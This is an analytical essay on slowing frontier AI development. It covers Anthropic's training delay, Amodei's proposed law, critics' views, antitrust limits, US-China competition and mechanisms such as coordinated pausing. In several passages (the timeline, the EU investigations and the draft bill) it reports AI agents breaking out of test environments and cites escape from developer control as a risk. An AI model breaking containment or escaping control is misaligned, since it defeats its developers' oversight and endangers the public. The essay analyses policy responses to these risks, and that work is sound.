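Lifland (2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*) used a model of AI progress to estimate how much time Anthropic's steps would gain before AI became dangerous. The median estimate was that the pretraining delay would gain only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Other research continues during the delay, and existing models can keep helping with it. Anthropic could therefore lose a good part of its lead while gaining the world very little time.

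Lifland expects a larger effect from the 14-day wait. If developers kept to it the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. For the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants in law, the estimated delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. All these figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

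A simple calculation shows what a wait does. Suppose a new model would let researchers work *k* times as fast as they do with the old one. If they must keep using the old model for *w* days, the time lost is:

delay = w × (1 − 1/k)

If the new model doubles their speed, a 14-day wait sets them back seven days, and a 90-day wait sets them back 45. If the new model makes them only 10% faster, the 14-day wait sets them back little more than a day. The delays add up over successive models, so a rule that covers every new model can slow development more than postponing one training run. A waiting period also slows development most when AI is speeding up research most, which is when Amodei thinks the extra time is needed.

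### Amodei and his critics

In the second essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian governments might build powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits from the technology. He believes companies can build AI safely if they make the right choices, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In September he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slow down more, he argues, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

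By Amodei's own estimate, safety research needs much more time than Anthropic has given it. In the first essay he argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. The six-week delay is 6 to 12% of that, even if every week of it counted. Amodei presents the November measures as first steps, and a longer slowdown would depend on the law he proposes.

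Lifland praises the second essay as a step in the right direction but thinks even a year or two would be too short. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so they think the risk can't become very small without an international agreement. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, they would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race. They would also rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research than rely on judging whether each model is safe enough.

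Critics also object to Anthropic's part in the race. Amodei admits that its strategy of setting an example works best when the company is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic pushes rivals to build superintelligence faster while the safety standards it encourages them to copy remain "woefully inadequate." But he agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed.

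Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to industry self-regulation, especially when guided by a company that is winning the race. Amodei's proposed law would partly meet this objection, because the government could block a model that its developer wanted to train or release. Until such a law passes, Anthropic decides for itself when the delay ends and whether to keep the 14-day wait.

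## Do AI developers have the motives that moved earlier industries?

Anthropic delayed its next model even though no law required it and no rival had agreed to do the same. Firms in earlier industries accepted limits because they feared a harsher law, were hurt by one another's failures or had something else to sell. AI developers have each of these motives to some extent, but the most obvious legal threats don't explain when they began calling for a slowdown.

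### Which laws might developers have feared?

The harshest proposal in Congress, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence, which they define broadly enough to include any AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. They announced the plan on September 3, 2026, after a series of AI cyberattacks (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*). In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they also propose to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules. A company that defied the ban would face the "corporate death penalty," and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. Nine days after the announcement, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

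Developers had little reason to expect Sen. Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on artificial superintelligence to become law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

Even an unlikely law can matter to a company if it would destroy the business. Suppose a ban would wipe out a developer's profit, while voluntary restraint would cost it 10% of that profit. If restraint removed all risk of a ban, it would be worthwhile only if the ban had been more than 10% likely. If restraint cost just 1%, the threshold would be 1%. Fear of a ban might therefore justify a cheap step, such as admitting outside evaluators, but is unlikely to justify an expensive one, especially since one company's restraint would reduce the risk only slightly.

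Anthropic had also asked for regulation before the bill existed. In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. The same month, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discussed an Anthropic essay that raised the possibility of a coordinated pause.

| 2026 | Governments and politicians | AI developers |
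|---|---|---|
| June | Two members of Congress circulate a draft of the FRONTIER Act | Anthropic asks for regulation and raises the idea of a coordinated pause |
| July | They introduce the FRONTIER Act | AI agents break out of test environments |
| August | The EU's enforcement powers take effect | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training |
| September | Sanders and Casar propose a ban; Trump calls the fears a "hoax" | Amodei, Altman and Musk call for a slowdown |
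| November | Voters oppose data centers; Trump rejects "robust regulation" | Anthropic delays its next model |

The July incidents fit this timing better than any bill does. Employees may have added to the pressure. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that September's calls followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned of a threat to humanity. Several employees of AI companies also endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. Developers compete hard for such employees, so keeping them may be a separate motive, which the six conditions leave out.

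#### Trump's changing position

President Trump was at first an obstacle to any federal law. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, 2026). His adviser David Sacks said the worry was becoming "a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). In early November Trump said he didn't mind guardrails, provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026).

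A company trying to prevent a federal law had less need to make concessions while the president himself opposed it. The prospects for such a law had not improved much by December, when Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

#### Europe's investigations

Europe posed a more immediate threat. By August 1 the European Commission was discussing the summer's break-ins with both companies, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The next day, it gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI. In October it disclosed that it had sent both companies formal questions, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called a first test of those rules. The companies had volunteered documents, but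 officials found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's sales were running at $65 billion a year in August. At that pace the largest fine would be about $2 billion, or eleven days' sales. The European Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which could cost far more. But lawyers disagree about whether the law covers these incidents, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

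Fear of the Commission may have encouraged both companies to tighten security in August. It explains the call for an industry-wide slowdown less well, because the Commission was asking about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, not about how fast the companies were progressing.

#### The bill that Anthropic circulated

Anthropic's private lobbying fits the pre-emption motive better than its public essays do. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had shown to congressional offices. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or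 a model escaping its developer's control.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act. Both would require outside evaluations and override state laws on frontier AI, such as California's. But Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before stopping a model. States would also lose the power to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including company security and the risks of automated AI research.

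Hashim also says that stronger state laws were imminent. If so, a company could gain by getting a weaker federal law passed first. But he suggests another motive, that Anthropic wanted to protect itself because the Trump administration had already targeted it. Requiring officials to go to court would limit any official, including a hostile one.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned older proposals into a bill and left out some things the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and argues that it is inadequate because a company that circulates a bill is showing Congress what it would accept. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the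 company also promised to revise the wording on state laws.

On December 7 Amodei admitted that the override was too broad and said Anthropic would support federal rules that mainly set a minimum, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026).

By autumn developers probably expected more regulation, mostly from the states and Europe. They had little reason to expect a federal law as strict as the one Amodei requested in November. His proposal would let the government block models that would have been hard to block under the October draft. A wish to head off stricter rules may still have played some part by then. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes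 would be a milder alternative.

Others openly urge the industry to pre-empt government regulation by regulating itself. City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, calls self-regulation close to a "get-out-of-jail-free card." The White House Accord follows that advice more closely than Amodei's proposals do.

### Does the public blame one company or the whole industry?

The public is uneasy about much more than the companies whose agents escaped. Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an October AP-NORC poll. On November 3, voters in ten states sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40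 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

A town that rejects data centers shuts out careful developers along with careless ones. But opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, which more thorough model testing wouldn't address. City Journal argues that the movement also draws on people's other anxieties about AI. If so, safer conduct by developers might reduce opposition slightly, though the votes alone aren't evidence of that.

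Politicians also tend to blame the whole industry. After the summer's incidents, Sanders said that "Big Tech companies are losing control of the technology they are developing." Amodei expected this kind of judgment, or at least thought it fair, writing that it would be a mistake to dismiss the Hugging Face break-in as one company's failure and that every frontier developer should act as if it had happened to them. The European Commission, by contrast, questioned the two companies that had disclosed incidents. Regulators who can demand documents are better able than voters to tell developers apart.

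Some investors think warnings about AI hurt the industry's reputation. Kahn reports that Gavin Baker accused Amodei of turning the public against AI and adding to opposition to data centers. Amodei replied that the cause was "a crisis of trust," and that AI companies, including his own, hadn't yet delivered the benefits they had promised. If Baker is right, a desire to protect the industry's reputation would be a poor explanation for calling for a slowdown.

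Barnett and King measured shared reputation in the chemical industry by how one company's accident affected its rivals' share prices. Nobody could do the same for OpenAI and Anthropic last summer, because neither had publicly traded shares. Customers didn't obviously desert either company, and OpenAI still had more demand in September than it could serve. Now that Anthropic has listed its shares, researchers can measure how their price moves when another developer has a serious incident.

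For now, voters judge AI developers as a group more than customers do. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear utilities had a stronger reason to police one another than AI developers have now, because one bad plant could threaten the operation of all the others.

### What could a developer sell instead?

DuPont could afford to stop selling CFCs because it expected to sell their replacements at much higher prices. An AI developer that holds back its most capable model has no equally good product to sell instead, but it can earn money in other ways.

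An AI developer could sell safer or more reliable models. Customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes in their own work, but they have less reason to pay for safeguards that stop it from helping somebody else build a weapon. In the ABC News article, Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, suggests judging AI companies as people judge airlines, by whether their planes arrive on time and don't crash. But airline passengers are among those killed in a crash, whereas much of the harm from AI could fall on people who never bought it. A law might be needed to create the market, as with CFC substitutes. If every developer had to meet a high safety standard, the one that met it most cheaply would gain an advantage.

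A developer could also sell its best model only to customers it has checked. If it sold to a fifth of its usual customers, it would have to charge each of them five times as much to earn the same revenue. It would lose less revenue when computing power is scarce, because a company that can't serve everybody has to turn some customers away anyway. This advantage lasts only as long as the shortage does and rivals don't offer an equally good model to everyone.

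Models already on the market are the most important source of income. Anthropic's sales pace rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by August, and delaying the next model doesn't stop those sales.

A slowdown could raise profits if every developer joined it. Suppose a model costs 20 to train. It earns 10 a month while it is as good as its rivals' models, and 4 a month once they overtake it. If all developers replace their models every four months, each model earns 40, which leaves a profit of 5 a month after training costs. If they all wait six months, each model earns 60, and profit rises to about 6.7 a month. If one company waits six months while the others keep to four, its model earns 48, and its profit falls to about 4.7 a month.

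Income from existing models can replace income from new ones mainly when competitors also hold back. Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated strategy could give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." But if sales grow largely because each model attracts new customers by doing work the last one couldn't, even an industry-wide slowdown would cost developers money.

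### What do investors expect?

On November 19 Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At that day's closing price, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, or about 27 times its August sales pace. Investors usually pay that much only if they expect sales to grow several times over, and Karpf notes that Anthropic had been telling them its potential market was $30 trillion. A long delay would put that growth at risk.

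So far, investors haven't punished Anthropic for holding back. Amodei's September essay was public when they bought the shares. He announced the training delay eleven days after trading began, and the shares rose sharply that day. By December 4 they stood about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). Investors may think a six-week delay costs little, or that a company willing to wait must be confident of its position. They might react very differently to a year-long delay.

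Shareholders would also struggle to overrule Anthropic's leaders. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). Unhappy investors can still sell their shares, and a lower share price would reduce the value of employees' shares and make it harder to raise money for computing power.

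Amodei says that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Investors who bought shares in November had been warned about this approach.

OpenAI avoided answering to public shareholders when it decided not to go public in 2026, but it still needs private investors, who also expect growth. Reports of slowing growth suggest it may have had a commercial reason to wait as well as a safety one. Neither company has yet shown what it would do if its investors demanded that it release a model it considered unsafe.

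### Do they want to shut out competitors?

Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to serve its own interests. In October 2025 he said it was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In September 2026 he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves, and opposed both an antitrust exemption that would let them "form a cartel" and an approval process that would replace ordinary product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

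The charge is plausible because developers could profit from slowing down together, as in the example of longer replacement cycles. Stricter scrutiny of open-weight models would also help companies that keep their weights private, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out. Some critics support regulation, including Noah (2026), who wants the government to regulate AI but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*). Karpf adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it proposed that everyone slow down.

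Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has backed exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or cover only the most capable models. If complying with a rule cost $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual sales at its August pace, but half the revenue of a startup with sales of $100 million. A startup exempt from the rule would pay nothing and may gain on its larger competitors.

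An exemption for small companies doesn't help a large one that publishes its models' weights. A rule that required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would be easy for Anthropic to follow and impossible for such a competitor. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their specific risks, so the effect on these competitors will depend on the details of any bill he supports.

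The companies' conduct also weakens the charge somewhat. Altman said OpenAI didn't need a law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety, and Anthropic did what Sacks had challenged it to do with its November delay. Anthropic was also the only major AI company to back California's S.B. 53 publicly, according to The Decoder. If that law had mainly protected large developers from small ones, the other major companies should have wanted it too. Even Sacks conceded in March 2026 that Anthropic's motives might be ideological, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site.

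### How could outsiders tell, and would it matter?

A sincere company and a self-interested one could publish the same essay, so a company's choices are better evidence of its motives when sincerity and self-interest would lead it to act differently.

| Situation | A self-interested developer would | A sincere developer would | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lobbies in private | Ask for weaker rules than it supports in public | Ask for much the same rules | Anthropic's October draft was weaker than its November proposals |
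| A bill exempts small competitors | Oppose the exemption | Accept it if the risk is low | Amodei says he supports such exemptions |
| It falls well behind its rivals | Stop supporting limits that keep it behind | Keep supporting them | None: the leading companies are nearly level |
| Congress considers a strict law that leaves states free to go further | Try to weaken it | Support it, even at some cost | Amodei has promised support, but no vote has tested it |

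The October draft is the strongest evidence of self-interest, though Anthropic wrote it before turning its ideas on pacing into a proposed law. The November delay is the best evidence of sincerity, but its cost is uncertain and the share price rose. A company may also have both motives, as DuPont probably did.

A company's motive for supporting a limit has little effect on whether the limit reduces danger. Ending CFCs helped the ozone layer regardless of what DuPont hoped to earn. But a self-interested company has more reason to seek exceptions for its own products, as DuPont did for HCFCs, and to drop its support once a rule favors its rivals. A company can also honestly believe in a rule that happens to suit it, so sincerity doesn't guarantee that the rule is sound. Legislators can judge each clause by what it would cost each developer, without deciding whether Amodei means what he writes.

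## Could a self-limiting standard hold among AI developers?

AI developers have some reasons to adopt a limit, but keeping one may be harder. In earlier industries, costly standards lasted when they covered nearly every competitor, somebody could check compliance, and violators lost something they valued. Developers could probably meet these conditions more easily within the United States than between the United States and China.

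### How many companies would have to agree?

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. About as many American companies made CFCs in bulk in the 1970s, and they lost sales because European producers didn't limit their own. Chinese developers are the competitors most likely to stay outside an American AI standard.

China's best models trail America's by several months or more, according to the Brookings Institution, which is consistent with Amodei's estimate. If every American developer held back for a year, customers could probably download a Chinese model as good as any the Americans were selling, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights.

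The United States tries to keep China behind by restricting exports of advanced AI chips. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that China's best chips are falling further behind, partly because of these controls. But Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, cites evidence of smuggling and warns that the controls have pushed China to invest in its own chip industry. Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in foreign data centers. A rule that took effect in November 2026 requires licenses for many of these arrangements, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot would expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost such access entirely.

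Chip controls may give American companies more room to slow down than the gap between American and Chinese models suggests. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. On those figures, the American company could keep pace while using less than a third of its computing power for research.

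Chinese developers have stayed within about a year of American ones, although they would be falling steadily further behind if computing power decided everything. They may have kept up because following takes fewer resources than leading. They can copy published methods or train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). The newsletter mtslive speculates in *America First* that a slowdown in America might therefore slow Chinese developers too. But Parrack warns that the theft of an American model's weights could wipe out much of the lead overnight.

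None of the agreements reported from the US–China talks of autumn 2026 would stop a Chinese company from training a more capable model. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America found no mention of it in the written statements.

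### Can a country slow down by more than its lead?

Amodei says democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. If the United States is nine months ahead and China doesn't slow down, a nine-month delay uses up the whole lead. Amodei therefore wants to keep export controls, which may lengthen the lead, while seeking an agreement with China that would make the lead less important. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) also calls for ensuring that China holds back in return.

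People who disagree with Amodei often disagree about how bad it would be to fall behind. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) quotes Chris Brose, president of the defense company Anduril, who says a lost lead may be impossible to recover because better AI builds better AI. If so, even giving up most of the lead would be reckless. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, and asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter.

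Most safety proposals would only slightly reduce America's lead over China in AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that they would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. That estimate doesn't cover a long pause by the United States alone.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model that can be used to test Amodei's rule. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, every team gets 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the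 enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's skill, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader takes care *s*, the second team can win only by taking less care than *s* − *d*. It would then get slightly less than *s* − *d*, compared with (1 − *e*) × *s* if it let the leader win. The leader can therefore stay ahead as long as its care is no greater than:

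*s* = *d* ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1

If dropping all precautions would save a team ten months and the leader is two months ahead, *d* is 0.2.

| Enmity | Leader's care | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

When enmity between the teams is complete, the leader spends exactly its two-month lead on safety, consistent with Amodei's rule. When there is less enmity, it can spend more than its lead, because the second team would rather lose than take too great a risk to win. A promise to share AI's benefits with rivals could therefore make slowing down safer, much as a longer lead would.

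Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger can rise when teams know more about one another's skill, because closely matched teams then cut back on safety. This is a reason to worry about companies publishing how capable their unreleased models are, but a weaker argument against inspectors, who can check a company's precautions without telling its competitors how advanced its models are.

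Conditions in 2026 differ from the model in ways that mostly favor cooperation. Developers release new models every few months, so they can respond if a rival breaks a promise. Carelessness can also slow a developer down. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. In the model every failure is a catastrophe, but the summer's break-ins were not catastrophic and still served as a warning to every developer. However, if recursive self-improvement gave one company a permanent lead, the race would again have a single winner.

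*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, starts from a less extreme situation, in which customers, courts and regulators normally give companies some reason to make safe products. It lists five factors that make cooperation more likely.

| Factor | Conditions in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers trust one another to cooperate | Mixed: four leaders called for a slowdown, but only two companies had disclosed training pauses by early September |
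| All gain if all cooperate | Fairly strong: they would have time for safety work and could sell existing models for longer |
| A company loses little by cooperating alone | Weak for long delays, because the leaders are nearly level |
| A company gains little by cheating | Weak, because a better model attracts customers and speeds up research |
| All suffer if nobody cooperates | Stronger since the summer's incidents |

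When Askell and her colleagues wrote, no company was earning tens of billions of dollars a year from AI models. A company now has much more to lose if it waits and its competitors don't, and a shared fear of accidents may not outweigh that loss.

### What can outsiders check?

An agreement needs to limit something that an inspector can observe.

| What a rule might limit | How well outsiders could check |
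|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Easily, because anyone can see what a company sells |
| Owning computing power | Fairly well, because data centers are large, though smuggling and rentals hide some use |
| Training a large model | Partly, because training ties up thousands of chips for weeks but can look from outside like serving customers |
| Using a new model inside the company | Only with access to staff and records |
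| Finding better algorithms | Hardly at all, because a discovery may be a few lines of code |

Limits on computing power would be the easiest to check in another country, but they would weaken over time. Ball estimates that algorithms become about 400% more efficient each year. At that rate, the same chips could do five times as much useful training after one year and 25 times as much after two. Governments could require chips that monitor their own use, but Ball objects that this would build a security weakness into every advanced chip and might let the government spy on users.

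Internal use is harder to check and may matter more. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, warn that companies may use their best models internally for long periods to speed up research, without regulators knowing. Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts this kind of use, but customers can't tell whether the company is complying. Khan adds that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still arguing in December over measures of progress.

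Evaluators working inside companies could fill much of this gap. Amodei wants them to report incidents and examine how a company trains its models, not just the finished products. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company has no such power, and the company may be able to end the arrangement.

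Evaluators also need a way to report findings without revealing trade secrets, since cuts like those Anthropic made to METR's review make the conclusions hard to check. Khan suggests, in discussing OpenAI's proposed transparency reports, that companies file a complete version confidentially with a regulator, which could judge whether the cuts in the public version were justified. The same arrangement would work for evaluators' reports. It wouldn't help with China, since neither government seems likely to let the other's inspectors into its leading AI companies.

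### What would a cheat lose?

Even a voluntary standard can affect a lawsuit. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which an American court held that the owner of a tugboat without a working radio had failed in its duty of care, although tugboats commonly sailed without one. A radio would have cost little compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, a court might find an AI developer negligent for ignoring a sensible precaution, whether or not the developer had signed a standard requiring it.

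Lawsuits are a weak deterrent to the worst accidents, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading, runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected payout is at most $17.5 billion. Thomas (2026) makes a similar point in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, and adds that insurers would struggle to fill the gap. Private American nuclear insurers, pooled together, offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft. Cybersecurity insurers took decades to reduce their customers' risks, mainly by getting them to adopt basic precautions such as installing updates on time.

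Chip and cloud suppliers could hurt a developer much faster by cutting off its computing power. But they earn money from every customer they keep, and Google makes many of its own chips. Suppliers may be more useful as a source of warnings. Mowshowitz's *AI #173* reports that in June 2026 the White House used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials blamed a way around Fable's safeguards that they had heard about from Amazon, which sells Anthropic computing power. The government can therefore impose a severe penalty at short notice, but companies can't plan around one that isn't based on a published standard.

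Large customers could refuse to buy from developers that break a standard. American research funders will soon require grant recipients to do this with DNA suppliers. In June, OpenAI proposed something similar for federal purchases, but Khan points out that it depends on tests and audits that don't exist yet. Expulsion from an industry group would matter less. Thomas says that every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, but membership isn't legally required, so an expelled company could keep selling its models.

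### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

American antitrust law makes it risky for developers to punish one another, or even to agree on a limit. The Sherman Act forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering the companies' reasons. They judge others by the "rule of reason," which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition. Courts usually treat an agreement simply to produce less like price-fixing, because scarcity raises prices.

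The Supreme Court considered a safety defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court rejected the defense without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that the rule of reason concerns only an agreement's effect on competition, and that an industry that considers competition harmful should take its case to Congress.

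AI developers could argue that a common safety test helps competition by improving their products. That argument is much weaker for an agreement to delay every product or make it less capable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies six days after Amodei's September essay. The subscribers claim that the companies' leaders agreed to slow down when they endorsed the essay, making paid subscriptions less valuable. An agreement may be hard to prove because the endorsements set no limit on any company's models. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself, so Anthropic's November delay would be lawful even in their view.

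Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." AI companies have also sought a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called that request "moat-digging," implying that the companies want to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. On the left, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

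Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also oppose an exemption, but many would welcome official guidance. For instance, the Justice Department could issue a business review letter saying whether it planned to challenge a proposed agreement. But a letter wouldn't stop customers from suing. One expert thinks the 1978 decision arguably prevents officials from trading off competition against safety at all. Guidance could make it easier to share test results, but it probably couldn't protect a joint limit on speed.

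Congress would have to exempt a joint limit from antitrust law or set the limit by law itself. Setting it by law would be simpler, because each company could comply without making an agreement with its competitors. Companies may also lobby together for such a law, since antitrust law generally allows joint requests to government.

### Three designs

Researchers have proposed several ways to combine coverage, checks and penalties. None would by itself bind a developer that operated only in China.

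| Design | Who takes part | Who checks | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | Volunteers, or everyone if a law requires it | Developers or a shared auditor | Public criticism, or a legal penalty |
| Supervised self-regulation | Every developer above a set size | An industry body under a federal agency | Fines, suspended models or a ban from the business |
| Private certification | Developers that choose to | Private bodies with a government license | Loss of protection from lawsuits |

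#### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for responding when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. Its developer would pause some of its work and notify the other developers, which would pause related work. They would all resume once adequate safeguards were in place. Because the others would pause too, a developer wouldn't fall behind by admitting a danger, so it would have less reason to hide a bad result.

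OpenAI's pause in August 2026, when it thought Astra might be Critical, came close to testing a voluntary standard. Anthropic also paused that summer, after incidents of its own, and no other leading developer had disclosed a pause by early September. No one had promised to join OpenAI, and its announcement apparently wasn't enough to make the others stop.

A binding agreement to pause might work better, but it would be easier to challenge under antitrust law. A legal requirement would bind developers without that antitrust risk, but Congress would have to decide in advance which test results should stop an entire industry.

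#### A supervised self-regulatory body

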